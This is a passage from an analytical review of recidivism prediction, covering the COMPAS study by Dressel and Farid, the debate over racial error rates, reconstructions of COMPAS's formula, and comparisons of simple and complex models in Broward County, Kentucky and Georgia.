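The experiment alone cannot support so strong a conclusion. It covered only one instrument and one county, and the participants matched the instrument's accuracy only after the researchers pooled 20 separate answers for each defendant. The paper also relies on earlier research, including, according to Dartmouth's announcement, a review in which eight of nine programs failed to predict accurately. A meta-analysis in its reference list, based on 28 reports on nine tools for predicting violence, was less critical. It found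 that the tools had about the same moderate accuracy and advised against relying on them alone for decisions that demand high accuracy, such as preventive detention. This evidence supports caution about how courts use the scores, but it falls well short of justifying abandoning the effort to predict recidivism.

In interviews and talks, Dressel and Farid often made a more modest point. Farid told Popular Science that judges might give more weight to a score from complicated-sounding software than to the news that "12 people online think this person is high risk". At Harvard in March 2018, Dressel said people should not conclude from the research that humans are as good as machines. According to the Berkman Klein Center's notes on the talk, *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, the lesson was that neither is very accurate. Dressel held to this view after the 2020 replication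 found conditions in which algorithms do better. In Scientific American's *Will Past Criminals Reoffend?*, she argued that tools with so much influence over people's lives should have to meet a higher standard than 65 to 70 percent accuracy.

Newspapers focused on whether software could outperform people. A *New York Times* headline read "Can software predict crime? Maybe so, but no better than a human", and *The Guardian* reported that software was "no more accurate than untrained humans". Farid had encouraged this reading in Wired's *Crime-Predicting Algorithms May Not Fare Much Better Than Untrained Humans* (2018), where he said there was "essentially no difference" between the software and people answering an online survey "for a buck".

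Several news reports blurred the difference between the accuracy of individual participants and that of groups of 20. Wired gave 67 percent as the participants' overall accuracy without mentioning that it came from pooled votes. Another article, preserved in the AI Incident Database, said that the median participant scored 67 percent and beat COMPAS by two points, when the median participant actually scored 64 percent, about one point below COMPAS. Inverse's *Common Computer Program Is Just as Bad as People at Predicting Recidivism* said that "untrained individuals" matched the program. Pacific Standard's *Does Big Data Belong in Courtrooms?* gave the correct figures for individuals, 63 percent against 65 for COMPAS, but said that the difference was not significant, although the paper's test had found that it was. Yong distinguished the two results, describing COMPAS as "barely better than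 individual guessers, and no better than a crowd."

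## Race and the two kinds of error

Dressel and Farid claimed that COMPAS is "no more accurate or fair" than untrained people, and the claim about fairness concerns race. They took their measure of fairness from ProPublica's 2016 investigation, which counted COMPAS's wrong predictions separately for Black and white defendants.

### ProPublica's finding and Northpointe's reply

ProPublica treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend, as Dressel and Farid later did. It published the error rates below, and the other percentages can be calculated from its counts.

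| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the file | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Medium or high score | 59% | 35% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 67% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share reoffending, medium and high scores | 63% | 59% |

Among people who had no new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were far more likely than Black defendants to have a low score. Even when the reporters counted only high scores as predictions of reoffending, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be false positives.

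ProPublica also used a regression to check whether age, sex, prior crimes, the seriousness of the charge and later reoffending could explain the gap. It reported that Black defendants were still 45 percent more likely to get a medium or high score. That figure is for a man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior crimes and does not reoffend. In the model, his chance of a medium or high score is about 18 percent if he is white and 26 percent if he is Black. The model sorts age into only three bands and gives every additional prior crime the same weight, so some of the gap it attributes to race could be due to finer differences in age or criminal record.

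Northpointe rejected the analysis. According to Demirchyan's summary in *Algorithmic fairness* (2025), the company held that a tool is fair if its positive predictions are right equally often for each group. The last row of the table supports Northpointe, since medium or high scores were right at similar rates, 63 percent of the time for Black defendants and 59 percent for white defendants.

Outside researchers backed the company on this point. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, plotted the share of people who reoffended at each score from 1 to 10 and found that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp reached the same conclusion with a regression and wrote that ProPublica's report rested on faulty statistics. Flores and Lowenkamp later co-wrote the Holsinger group's critique of the Dartmouth study.

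ProPublica found some evidence that COMPAS scores don't mean the same thing for Black and white defendants. High-risk white defendants reoffended at 3.61 times the rate of low-risk white defendants, while the ratio for Black defendants was 2.99, which suggests that the score distinguishes risk less well among Black defendants. But the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and by another of ProPublica's measures, COMPAS ranked people equally well in both groups.

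According to Barenstein, the 998 reoffenders wrongly included in ProPublica's file hardly affect the false positive and false negative rates. The mistake added only reoffenders, so the false positive rate, which is calculated from non-reoffenders, stays the same. The false negative rate barely changes because the extra reoffenders had scores similar to those of the other reoffenders. However, the extra reoffenders inflate the base rates and the shares in the last row.

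### The same errors in the 2018 study

Dressel and Farid calculated these rates for their 1,000 defendants. The rows for participants use the pooled predictions.

| | Accuracy, Black / white | False positive rate, Black / white | False negative rate, Black / white |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 64.9% / 65.7% | 40.4% / 25.4% | 30.9% / 47.9% |
| Participants, race not shown | 68.2% / 67.6% | 37.1% / 27.2% | 29.2% / 40.3% |
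| Participants, race shown | 66.2% / 67.6% | 40.0% / 26.2% | 30.1% / 42.1% |

In all three rows, accuracy is nearly equal for the two groups, but the errors differ. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely to be predicted to reoffend. Among those who did, white defendants were more likely to be predicted not to.

The gap between the false positive rates for Black and white defendants is 15 percentage points for COMPAS, 14 for participants who knew the defendant's race and 10 for participants who did not. These differences involve too few defendants to show that people are fairer than the software when they don't know the defendant's race. If the sample had the same racial makeup as ProPublica's file, it included roughly 225 Black defendants who did not reoffend. Among them, COMPAS produced only seven or eight more false positives than the participants who did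 not know the defendant's race.

When race was shown, the participants' false positive rate for Black defendants was about three points higher, a difference of six or seven defendants. Some of that difference may be due to the change of participants. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* (2019), Dressel and Farid found that participants' age, gender and education did not affect accuracy, which makes it less likely that a different mix of participants hid a large effect of showing race. Race could still have influenced individual answers even though the pooled results were similar, and Tan and colleagues later examined this question.

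The figures also allow a rough comparison by Northpointe's standard. The COMPAS row implies that about 56 percent of the Black defendants in the sample and 40 percent of the white defendants reoffended. At those rates, about 68 percent of the Black defendants and 57 percent of the white defendants whom COMPAS predicted would reoffend did so. For the predictions of participants who did not see race, the figures are about 71 and 59 percent. COMPAS and the participants therefore appear to perform similarly under either side's definition of fairness.

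### How people who never saw race produced the gap

Suppose a participant predicts that everyone with three or more prior convictions will reoffend and that no one else will. If 40 percent of Black non-reoffenders and 25 percent of white non-reoffenders have that many convictions, the false positive rates will be 40 and 25 percent. The participant would produce this gap even without knowing anyone's race.

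Dressel gave much the same explanation to Dartmouth College. Across the United States, Black people are more likely than white people to have prior crimes on their record, so a forecaster who relies on the record will rate more of them as medium or high risk. Farid said in Popular Science that leaving race out of an algorithm is not enough because "there are other things that are proxies for race."

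Age adds to the effect because Black defendants in the file are younger on average than white defendants. In ProPublica's regression, age was the strongest predictor of a medium or high score, and defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely to get one as those aged 25 to 45. The case descriptions gave both age and prior convictions, so participants had enough information to reproduce COMPAS's pattern.

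Prior convictions do not fully explain the racial gap in COMPAS's errors. Chouldechova looked only at people charged with misdemeanors, the least serious category, and grouped them by number of priors. False positive rates rose with the number of priors in both races, but Black defendants still had higher rates than white defendants with similar records. Age and information that COMPAS uses but the participants never saw may explain some of the remaining gap.

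The choice of inputs can also widen the gap unnecessarily. In *Predictive Power at What Cost?*, Jabri (2019) used data on Broward County defendants from 2013 to 2016 to test the effect of adding neighborhood data to a risk tool. The addition improved prediction only negligibly but substantially widened the differences in false positive rates by race and economic status.

O'Malley's notes on Dressel's 2018 Harvard talk make the stronger claim that the results show racial bias already present in the data. That may be true, but the experiment can't establish it, because the same pattern would appear if every record were accurate and the two groups reoffended at different rates.

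### Why equal scores give unequal errors

Chouldechova showed that the two sides' findings are connected by simple arithmetic. Call the base rate *p*, and call the share of flagged people who reoffend PPV, for positive predictive value. Then, for any group and any yes-or-no prediction:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

The formula follows from counting people. In a group of 1,000 defendants with a base rate of 0.5, 500 reoffend. With a false negative rate of 0.35, the tool flags 65 percent of them, or 325. With a PPV of 0.6, these 325 are 60 percent of everyone it flags, so it also flags about 217 people who do not reoffend. The false positive rate is therefore 217 out of 500, or about 43 percent.

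If the base rate is 0.4 and the other two numbers stay the same, the tool correctly flags 260 of the 400 reoffenders and wrongly flags about 173 of the 600 non-reoffenders, a false positive rate of only 29 percent. Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each, but the false positive rates still differ by 14 points.

If the base rates differ, an imperfect tool cannot have the same PPV, false positive rate and false negative rate in both groups. Suppose a court required a false positive rate of 29 percent in both groups and PPV stayed at 0.6. The tool would then miss 57 percent of the reoffenders in the group with the higher base rate, compared with 35 percent in the other. In practice, the court would need a higher threshold for flagging Black defendants than white defendants, and some defendants with the same score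 would be treated differently because of their race.

Chouldechova's inference from equal scores to equal PPV doesn't quite hold. Even if each score from 1 to 10 carries the same risk for both groups, PPV depends on how flagged people's scores are distributed between 5 and 10. White defendants' scores cluster at the low end of the scale, while Black defendants' scores are spread evenly across it. Flagged Black defendants therefore tend to have higher scores than flagged white defendants, which would help explain why their PPV is 63 percent, compared with 59 percent for white defendants. This difference doesn't make equal error rates possible, because the formula relating PPV to error rates holds for whatever values a tool has.

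ProPublica's figures show how much the base rate affects the false positive rate. If white defendants had had the Black defendants' base rate of 51 percent, with their own PPV and false negative rate unchanged, their false positive rate would have been 38 percent instead of 23. That increase is about two thirds of the gap between their actual rate and the Black defendants' 45 percent.

The gap in false positive rates also depends on how accurate the predictions are. If PPV in the worked example were 0.9 instead of 0.6, the false positive rates would be about 7 and 5 percent. Unequal base rates produce such a large gap in Broward County partly because neither COMPAS nor the participants predict recidivism very well.

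Researchers have found similar patterns in some other places, but not in all. The Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019) reports a test in New York City in which a risk tool was about equally accurate across racial groups but wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often. *Determining Racial Equity in Pretrial Risk Assessment*, an article in *Federal Probation*, found that Black defendants tended to have higher scores but that race did not predict false positive rates. Most of the argument over the Broward data has concerned only Black and white defendants. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) reported evidence of disparate impact on Hispanic defendants, although in ProPublica's regression they were less likely than comparable white defendants to get a medium or high score.

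### Is COMPAS "no more fair"?

The case for taking unequal errors seriously rests on their consequences for defendants. Chouldechova considers a policy under which a flagged defendant gets a harsher penalty than an unflagged one. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average difference in penalty between the races is the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. Suppose a court held every flagged defendant in jail for 30 days and released everyone else. At ProPublica's rates, among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would spend an average of 13.5 days in jail and white defendants 7. This difference could exist even if a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending for both races. If a high score led to help instead, such as a place in a treatment program, the people wrongly flagged would receive something useful.

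On the other reading, unequal errors result from unequal base rates and reveal little about the tool. Holsinger and colleagues argue against Dressel and Farid that when a tool's positive predictions are equally reliable for both groups, different rearrest rates must lead to different error rates, so it is a mistake to use those error rates to measure bias. Demirchyan adds the moral argument that forcing the error rates to match makes predictions less accurate for the group with the lower base rate, whose members could then reasonably complain of unfair treatment.

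The arithmetic is correct, but its base rates are rates of new arrests, which depend on policing as well as on crime. Holsinger and colleagues quote Dressel and Farid's warning that police arrest Black people for drug offenses at nearly four times the rate for white people. If police are more likely to catch Black offenders, then when Black and white defendants with the same score have the same risk of arrest, the Black defendants have a lower risk of committing a crime. The score would then be unfair to Black defendants in a way that equal PPV on arrest records would conceal.

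Neither side's argument undermines the comparison in the 2018 paper, because Dressel and Farid applied the same measures to COMPAS and to people, for the same defendants and the same arrests. Even someone who thinks error rates are a poor test of fairness should expect a fairer forecaster to do better on some measure, and COMPAS did no better than people on either of the two in dispute. "No more fair" is therefore a reasonable summary of the results for this sample, if it means only that COMPAS showed no advantage over the participants, not that it is biased in a way that people are not.

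The result also gives little reason to expect that dropping the software would remove the disparity. Mayson argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* that this kind of inequality is inherent in prediction, whether a person or an algorithm does it. The participants are an example, since they saw only seven facts and no mention of race, and still made the same kinds of mistakes. Judges might do better or worse, because they usually know the defendant's race and see much else that the case descriptions left out.

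## The two-feature model and what COMPAS uses

Dressel and Farid gave a standard statistical model the same seven facts about each defendant that their participants saw, then tried it with fewer. A version that used only age and number of prior convictions was as accurate as COMPAS. The company that sells COMPAS replied that Dressel and Farid had misdescribed its product, and a second research team then tried to work out from the published scores how COMPAS calculates them.

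### How logistic regression works

Logistic regression turns facts about a person into a probability. The model multiplies each fact by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. With two facts:

z = b₀ + b₁ × age + b₂ × prior convictions

probability of reoffending = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, a positive sum gives a higher probability, and a negative sum gives a lower one. A computer finds the constant and weights that best fit past cases with known outcomes.

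Suppose the constant is 1, the weight on age is −0.05 and the weight on prior convictions is 0.15. These numbers are invented. For a 24-year-old with six prior convictions, the sum is 1 − 1.2 + 0.9 = 0.7, which gives a 67 percent probability of reoffending. For a 52-year-old with one prior conviction, the sum is 1 − 2.6 + 0.15 = −1.45, which gives 19 percent. With a cutoff of 50 percent, the model predicts that the younger defendant will reoffend and the older one will not.

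With these weights, one more conviction raises the sum as much as being three years younger. The model predicts reoffending when the number of convictions exceeds (age − 20) / 3, so the threshold is two convictions at age 26 and ten at age 50. The calculation can be done by hand. Farid described the real model to Yong similarly, saying that young people with many prior convictions are high-risk and that "it's kind of obvious."

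### Training and testing on 7,214 defendants

For this part of the study, Dressel and Farid used ProPublica's full dataset. They fitted the model to a random 80 percent of the defendants, about 5,770 people, and tested it on the remaining 20 percent. They tested it on separate defendants because a model can pick up chance patterns in the group it was fitted to and so look more accurate on that group than it would on anyone else. They repeated this with 1,000 different random splits and averaged the results.

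| Method | Facts used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 7 | 66.6% |
| Logistic regression | 2 | 66.8% |
| Nonlinear support vector machine | 7 | 65.2% |
| COMPAS | disputed | 65.4% |

COMPAS is 65.4 percent accurate on the full file and 65.2 percent accurate on the 1,000 defendants whom the participants judged. Random samples of that size would typically differ from the full file by about a point, so the difference is not meaningful.

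The study used a nonlinear support vector machine to check whether logistic regression was too simple. In a logistic regression like this one, an extra conviction adds the same amount to the weighted sum whether the defendant is 19 or 45. A nonlinear support vector machine can draw a curved boundary between likely reoffenders and everyone else, so it can pick up combinations of facts that a weighted sum misses, but it predicted no better than the logistic regression. Farid told The Verge, for *Mechanical Turkers out-predicted COMPAS, a major judicial algorithm* (2018), that he would normally expect added data or complexity to improve accuracy, and that here it had not.

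The two-feature model's errors also differed by race in much the same way as those of COMPAS, according to Chicago Policy Review. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) found in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* that a model using only age, without prior convictions, was as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition.

equivant objected that the authors had probably developed and tested their two-question scale on the same data, which leads to "over-fitting" and exaggerates accuracy. The 80/20 splits answer most of this. A model with one constant and two weights also has little room to memorize the quirks of 5,770 people. However, Dressel and Farid found their pair of facts by trying every possible subset of the seven, and picking a winner afterward flatters it slightly.

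equivant is on firmer ground when it says that the study had no external sample. The model learned from Broward County defendants and made predictions about other Broward County defendants. Northpointe's *COMPAS Risk & Need Assessment System* (2012), a set of answers for agencies considering the product, says that the company built its general recidivism scale on people entering probation or awaiting sentence. The scale was meant to predict any arrest within two years, so the outcome was right, but the people were different. The two-feature model's lead of 1.4 points, about 100 defendants in the file, could easily come from this home advantage. It is not good evidence that the simple model would beat COMPAS in a county neither had seen.

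### Six inputs or 137

The abstract of *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* calls the two-feature model "nearly equivalent to COMPAS with its 137 features." In its response, equivant called this description "highly misleading." It said that the risk assessment "has six inputs only" and that most of the 137 items concern needs, meaning problems such as addiction or unemployment that a treatment program might address.

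Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) had already made this distinction. It separates risk scales, which are used to make predictions, from basic scales, most of which are "not meant to be predictive" and describe the person. According to the guide, a probation office can run the recidivism and violence scales by themselves and give the full assessment only to people who score moderate or high.

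Equivant's response does not list the six inputs. Rudin's team quotes the practitioners' guide's formula for the violence score, a weighted sum whose weights the company keeps secret. The formula subtracts for the defendant's current age and age at first arrest, and adds for past violence, problems with work or education, and a record of noncompliance. The last three of these five inputs are subscales, which contain 9, 12 and 5 questionnaire items, or 26 in all, according to Rudin and colleagues. The general recidivism score, which Dressel and Farid tested, uses subscales for criminal involvement, vocation and education, and substance abuse, with 4, 12 and 10 items, also 26 in all. So equivant's six probably counts subscales and the study's 137 counts questions, including questions not used in the risk score. A fairer comparison with the two-feature model would use about 26 questions plus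 two ages.

Even this is uncertain, because the public descriptions don't match. The Center for Court Innovation's *COMPAS Validation Study* (2016) says that the general score draws mainly on criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and juvenile delinquency, and doesn't mention work or education. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)*, a federal information sheet, lists general recidivism as the outcome and 137 as the number of items, so Dressel and Farid's mistake was easy to make.

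The correction makes the result less dramatic, since the gap between two facts and 28 is smaller than the gap between two and 137. COMPAS also isn't a particularly complex kind of model. Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019) describes a related pretrial scale as a weighted linear combination of risk factors. The two-feature model has the same form, although the company chose its scale's weights by a different statistical method.

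The correction does not change the accuracy figures. Dressel and Farid told Motherboard that two features did as well as COMPAS, however many features COMPAS uses (*Bail Algorithms Are As Accurate As Random People Doing an Online Survey*, 2018). The long questionnaire may be worth the time for planning treatment, but equivant's defense raises the question of what the other 26 inputs add to age and prior convictions for an agency that wants only a risk score.

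equivant had another argument, about the participants. Combining many opinions, it said, is a well-known way to make strong predictions, so COMPAS had matched a demanding standard. This is a reasonable point about the pooled votes of 20 people. It does nothing to explain the tie with the two-feature model, which pools no opinions at all.

### Rebuilding the formula from the scores

Rudin, Wang and Coker, all at Duke University, tried to recover part of the secret formula. ProPublica's data include the raw scores that COMPAS computes before it converts them to a 1-to-10 scale. The researchers added probation records from the county clerk, but they had no answers to the COMPAS questions on work, education or drug use.

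Their method depends on people with nothing in their record to raise the score. According to the documentation, a higher age and a higher age at first arrest lower the score, and everything else can only raise it. A person who has no earlier arrests and scores zero on every subscale should therefore have the lowest possible score for their age. If the file contains at least one such person for most ages, the lowest scores at each age show how much age contributes.

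Those lowest scores follow a curve, whereas the guide's formula implies a straight line because it subtracts the same amount for each additional year of age. Each year lowers the general score by 0.056 up to about age 33, by 0.033 from then until about 50, and by 0.021 after that. The curve for the violence score bends much more sharply. That score falls by 0.205 a year up to age 22 but by only 0.026 a year after 48, about an eighth as much.

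This undermines ProPublica's regression, which used three broad age bands, so an effect of age could appear as an effect of race. Rudin's team subtracted the age curve from the score and found that adding race barely improved predictions of the remainder. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are accounted for.

They also found that criminal history predicted the remainder of the score poorly, even with flexible machine-learning methods, which suggests that COMPAS depends only weakly on a person's record. If so, it might rely more on the answers the researchers could not see, such as how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above minimum wage. But they list other explanations, including flaws in their data and errors in the scores. They could not test any of this against the real formula, and they present the age curve as a conjecture.

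### Errors and secrecy

Rudin and colleagues also found people whose scores look wrong. One defendant had 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, and received a violence score of 1, the lowest possible. Another with a score of 1 had a charge of attempted murder on record, and prosecutors later charged him with armed sexual battery and kidnapping. An outsider can't tell whether someone typed in the wrong history or the formula produced these scores even with the correct history.

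The researchers argue that long questionnaires make such errors likely, but they overstate the problem when they say that an error rate of 1 percent per question could put several wrong entries on almost everyone's form. At that rate, if errors are independent, about 75 percent of 137-question forms would contain at least one wrong entry and about 40 percent would contain two or more. If only 26 questions affect the risk score, 23 percent of people would have an error in at least one of them. The company's correction about inputs therefore helps its case, although an error in nearly a quarter of assessments would still be a serious problem.

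People can still make typing errors when a scoring formula is public. In California, someone entered a criminal history incorrectly into a simple, public scoring system, and the defendant was released and murdered a bystander before trial. But a public formula lets a defendant or lawyer recalculate the score and find the mistake. *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, an invited commentary on the Duke paper, describes a Mr. Rodríguez, whom a parole board turned down based on an erroneous COMPAS score.

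Rudin's team accepts that protecting a company's formula normally gives it a reason to invest in research, but says that this doesn't justify secrecy here because public models predict equally well. They cite a rule that Rudin and other colleagues had published earlier. It predicts an arrest if the defendant is a man aged 19 or 20, is 21 or 22 with two or three prior offenses, or has more than three priors at any age. Anyone who reads the rule can see that it predicts no arrest for a 20-year-old woman with three priors, but predicts one when she is 21 with the same record. The researchers don't recommend using the rule, but cite it to show that people can criticize a rule they can read.

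### The maker's reply

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for Northpointe in the same journal. Rudin, Wang and Coker quote and respond to the reply's main points in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020).

On age, Jackson and Mendoza said that the Duke team had mistaken a "clearly informal description" for a technical one. They said the company wrote the guide for practitioners, and that details such as how it transforms variables were beyond the guide's scope. That is a fair description of such a guide, but in this reply they didn't dispute the curve. Rudin and colleagues took the reply as a sign that they had been right, and pointed out that the "informal description" was an equation.

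The company's objections to the work on criminal history were stronger. COMPAS counts arrests, while the researchers had counted charges, and one arrest can lead to many charges. Rudin's team redid the analysis with arrests and found a somewhat clearer pattern. They conceded that cleaner records might show how COMPAS uses criminal history. Their claim that COMPAS uses it only weakly is therefore the least secure part of the reconstruction. Jackson and Mendoza also noted that the models supposedly run without age still included age at first arrest, which carries much of the same information. This weakens the team's test of whether it had removed the whole effect of age, though the curve doesn't depend on that test.

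The company said that every agency using COMPAS already has "full access to all risk variables, logic, scoring processes" and guidance on proper use. It added that critics were confusing secrecy with complexity. According to Rudin's team, the company described the model as logistic regression with a small set of transformed inputs. It was also trying to make the model public under a patent, which the researchers welcomed as a big change. They replied that giving an agency access does not give access to the person it scores. After *Loomis*, a Wisconsin presentence report with a COMPAS score must warn that the company has invoked its proprietary rights to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors.

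The company also described safeguards against bad scores in its 2012 answers to agencies. It said that a test flags people whose predicted risk doesn't fit their criminal history, and that it checks the software's calculations against a separate statistical package. Staff can override a score, and the company expects them to do so in 8 to 15 percent of cases. It is unknown whether anyone in Broward County reviewed the defendant with 40 charges.

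### Equal accuracy, shared information and the limits of prediction

In the 2018 study, a model using two facts about each defendant predicted new arrests in ProPublica's data at least as well as COMPAS did, when a COMPAS score of 5 or more was counted as a prediction of a new arrest. This result doesn't show that the two models use the same information, or that no model could do better.

Their similar accuracy doesn't show that COMPAS relies only on age and prior convictions. Two models that are each wrong about a third of the time could disagree about as many as two thirds of the defendants, if they never made the same mistake. The participants' pooled predictions matched COMPAS's accuracy but differed from its predictions for nearly one defendant in three. Many different weightings of the same facts can also perform about equally well. *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable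 machine learning* reports 350 nearly optimal logistic regressions fitted to six facts from this same file. If the Duke team is even partly right about criminal history, COMPAS and the two-feature model reach the same accuracy in rather different ways.

The results leave open whether prediction can improve. Dressel and Farid suggested to Motherboard that there may be a cap on how well anyone can predict a person's future from historical data. Megan Stevenson, a law professor who studies risk assessment, told The Verge that the paper made her think the ceiling was lower than she had believed. They may be right, but one support vector machine using seven facts is a weak test of that. In the 2020 replication, Lin and colleagues fitted their own logistic regression to the Broward data and reached 68 percent, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS. COMPAS gained no visible advantage from using information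 about work or drugs that the simple models lack. But Northpointe chose its weights using data on people elsewhere, so the COMPAS results don't show how much the same information could have improved a model fitted to Broward County.

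## Simple and complex models in other data

Dressel and Farid tried only one complex method, using seven facts about defendants from one county. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a survey of artificial intelligence in judicial decisions, researchers generally presume that machine-learning methods beat simple linear models because machine-learning methods are designed mainly to predict new cases. Studies in Florida, Kentucky, Georgia and Catalonia have since tested that presumption more rigorously.

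"Simple" can mean that a model uses few inputs, or that it uses many inputs in a form a person can read and check. Readable models with many inputs have predicted about as well as the most complex ones. Models with only a few inputs come close, but they predict somewhat less well in the larger datasets.

### A rule list for Broward County

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, present a program called CORELS that searches for the best short list of if-then rules. On ProPublica's data it found this one, a version of the rule that Rudin's team later cited against COMPAS:

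1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three priors, predict a new arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three priors, predict a new arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no new arrest.

For example, a 24-year-old man charged with burglary who has three prior convictions is too old for the first two rules and one conviction short of the third, so the prediction is "no". The rules do not use the burglary charge, but the prediction would be "yes" if he were a year younger or had one more conviction.

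CORELS scores each list of rules by the share of cases it gets wrong, plus a small penalty for every rule. There are far too many lists to try one by one, so the program calculates the best score that any list starting with certain rules could reach. If it has already found a list with a better score, it discards every list that starts with those rules. When no lists are left to check, the best one found provably has the best possible score for the available rules, but only on the data used in the search. On defendants held out of the search, the lists were right 66.5 percent of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 66.0 percent of the time.

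Angelino and colleagues warn against using such lists to make policy, partly because the lists don't account for the different harms of the two kinds of error. The jump between ages 23 and 24 is another reason for caution, since a person's actual risk doesn't change that much when they turn 24.

### Florida and Kentucky

Wang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism*, made a much broader comparison, using data on 1,954 people from the Broward file and about 250,000 records from Kentucky's pretrial services. For each place, they predicted six outcomes (any new charge, and violent, drug, property, felony and misdemeanor charges) within six months and within two years, making twelve tasks. They counted only charges that ended in a conviction in Kentucky, but all charges in Broward, because they had no conviction records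 for the later charges there.

They also scored COMPAS and the Arnold Public Safety Assessment (PSA), two tools that courts already use. The PSA is a public point system based on age, the current charge and criminal history. The AUCs below are for predicting any new charge within two years.

| Model | Broward | Kentucky |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, many inputs | 0.670 | 0.745 |
| Random forest | 0.658 | 0.753 |
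| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.655 | 0.759 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.664 | 0.751 |
| Additive stumps | 0.651 | 0.748 |
| Single decision tree | 0.613 | 0.746 |
| RiskSLIM point score | 0.624 | 0.708 |
| Arnold PSA | 0.605 | 0.711 |
| COMPAS | 0.631 | not available |

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Boosting builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. Both calculations are too complex to follow by eye. An explainable boosting machine also uses trees, but it adds up separate contributions from each input and a few pairs of inputs, and a user can see each contribution on a chart. Additive stumps work similarly, assigning a fixed number of points for each threshold a person crosses, such as a third prior arrest.

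In the Broward data, the complex methods predicted no better than the simple ones, and logistic regression had a slightly higher AUC than either kind of tree model. In the Kentucky data, boosted trees had the highest AUC on all twelve tasks, but on the two-year tasks they beat the best readable model by less than 0.01. A difference of 0.01 means that, in one more pair out of a hundred, the model gives the higher score to the person who reoffended than to the one who didn't.

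RiskSLIM produces scores short enough to memorize. Its two-year score for Broward gives one point for being 31 or younger, one for four or more prior misdemeanor charges, and one for any charge in the last three years. A logistic formula with a constant of −2 converts totals of zero, one, two and three points into probabilities of 12, 27, 50 and 73 percent. The Kentucky score uses only the number of prior arrests, adding one point at two arrests, another at three and another at five.

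In Broward, RiskSLIM scored 0.624 on the general two-year outcome, against 0.670 for logistic regression. For that outcome, the figures don't support Wang and colleagues' claim that RiskSLIM did as well as the best black-box models. In Kentucky it trailed boosted trees by 0.051, which means it ranked about five fewer pairs in a hundred correctly. Still, a score that does little more than count arrests nearly matched the PSA, which has seven factors and whose developers used 1.5 million cases.

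The researchers then trained models in one place and tested them in the other. In predicting any new charge within two years, the black-box models and regressions trained in Kentucky had AUCs 0.035 to 0.060 lower in Broward than models trained there. The losses were larger for models trained in Broward and tested in Kentucky, up to 0.120 for one of the readable models. Age may be part of the reason. The risk of a new charge peaks between 18 and 29 in Broward but in the early to mid thirties in Kentucky, where none of the RiskSLIM scores use age. The researchers acknowledge that the difference between counting charges and counting convictions may also explain some of the loss.

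All nine models trained in Kentucky had lower AUCs in Broward (0.568 to 0.619) than COMPAS (0.631), which was also developed elsewhere. The comparison is rough because the Kentucky models were trained to predict convictions and could use only the inputs recorded in both places. But it suggests that much of local models' lead over COMPAS in Broward comes from being trained on local data. The 2018 study's two-feature model, also trained on Broward data, had the same advantage.

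### The forecasting challenge in Georgia

In 2021 the National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the research agency of the US Justice Department, ran an open competition to forecast reoffending. More than 70 teams took part. The agency supplied records on over 25,000 people whom Georgia had released from prison to parole between 2013 and 2015. Teams could see the outcomes for about 70 percent of these people and had to forecast the rest.

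Teams estimated each person's probability of a new arrest in the first year. The organizers then removed everyone who had been arrested, added information about supervision, such as drug tests and employment, and asked for forecasts of the second year and later the third. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome (1 for an arrest, 0 for none). Lower scores are better, and always estimating 50 percent gives a score of 0.25.

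In *The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge*, White, Applegarth and colleagues (2022) compared the winners with simple baselines that gave each person the average arrest rate for their age group, sex, race or some combination of these. The last column below is calculated from the published scores.

| | Best baseline | Best winning entry | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, year 1 | 0.210 | 0.190 | 9.5% |
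| Men, year 2 | 0.186 | 0.154 | 17.3% |
| Men, year 3 | 0.162 | 0.146 | 9.5% |
| Women, year 1 | 0.190 | 0.172 | 9.6% |
| Women, year 2 | 0.145 | 0.120 | 17.6% |
| Women, year 3 | 0.128 | 0.114 | 11.1% |

The winners clearly beat the baselines, but this provides little evidence about the two-feature model, because the baselines did not use criminal records. A baseline using age and prior arrests would have been the obvious comparison, and it would probably have performed closer to the winners.

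The large margins in the second year also call for caution, because the supervision figures were averages over all three years of parole and so contained information from after the date of the forecast. For example, a man arrested in the second year could lose his job, which would lower the employment figure that teams used to forecast that arrest.

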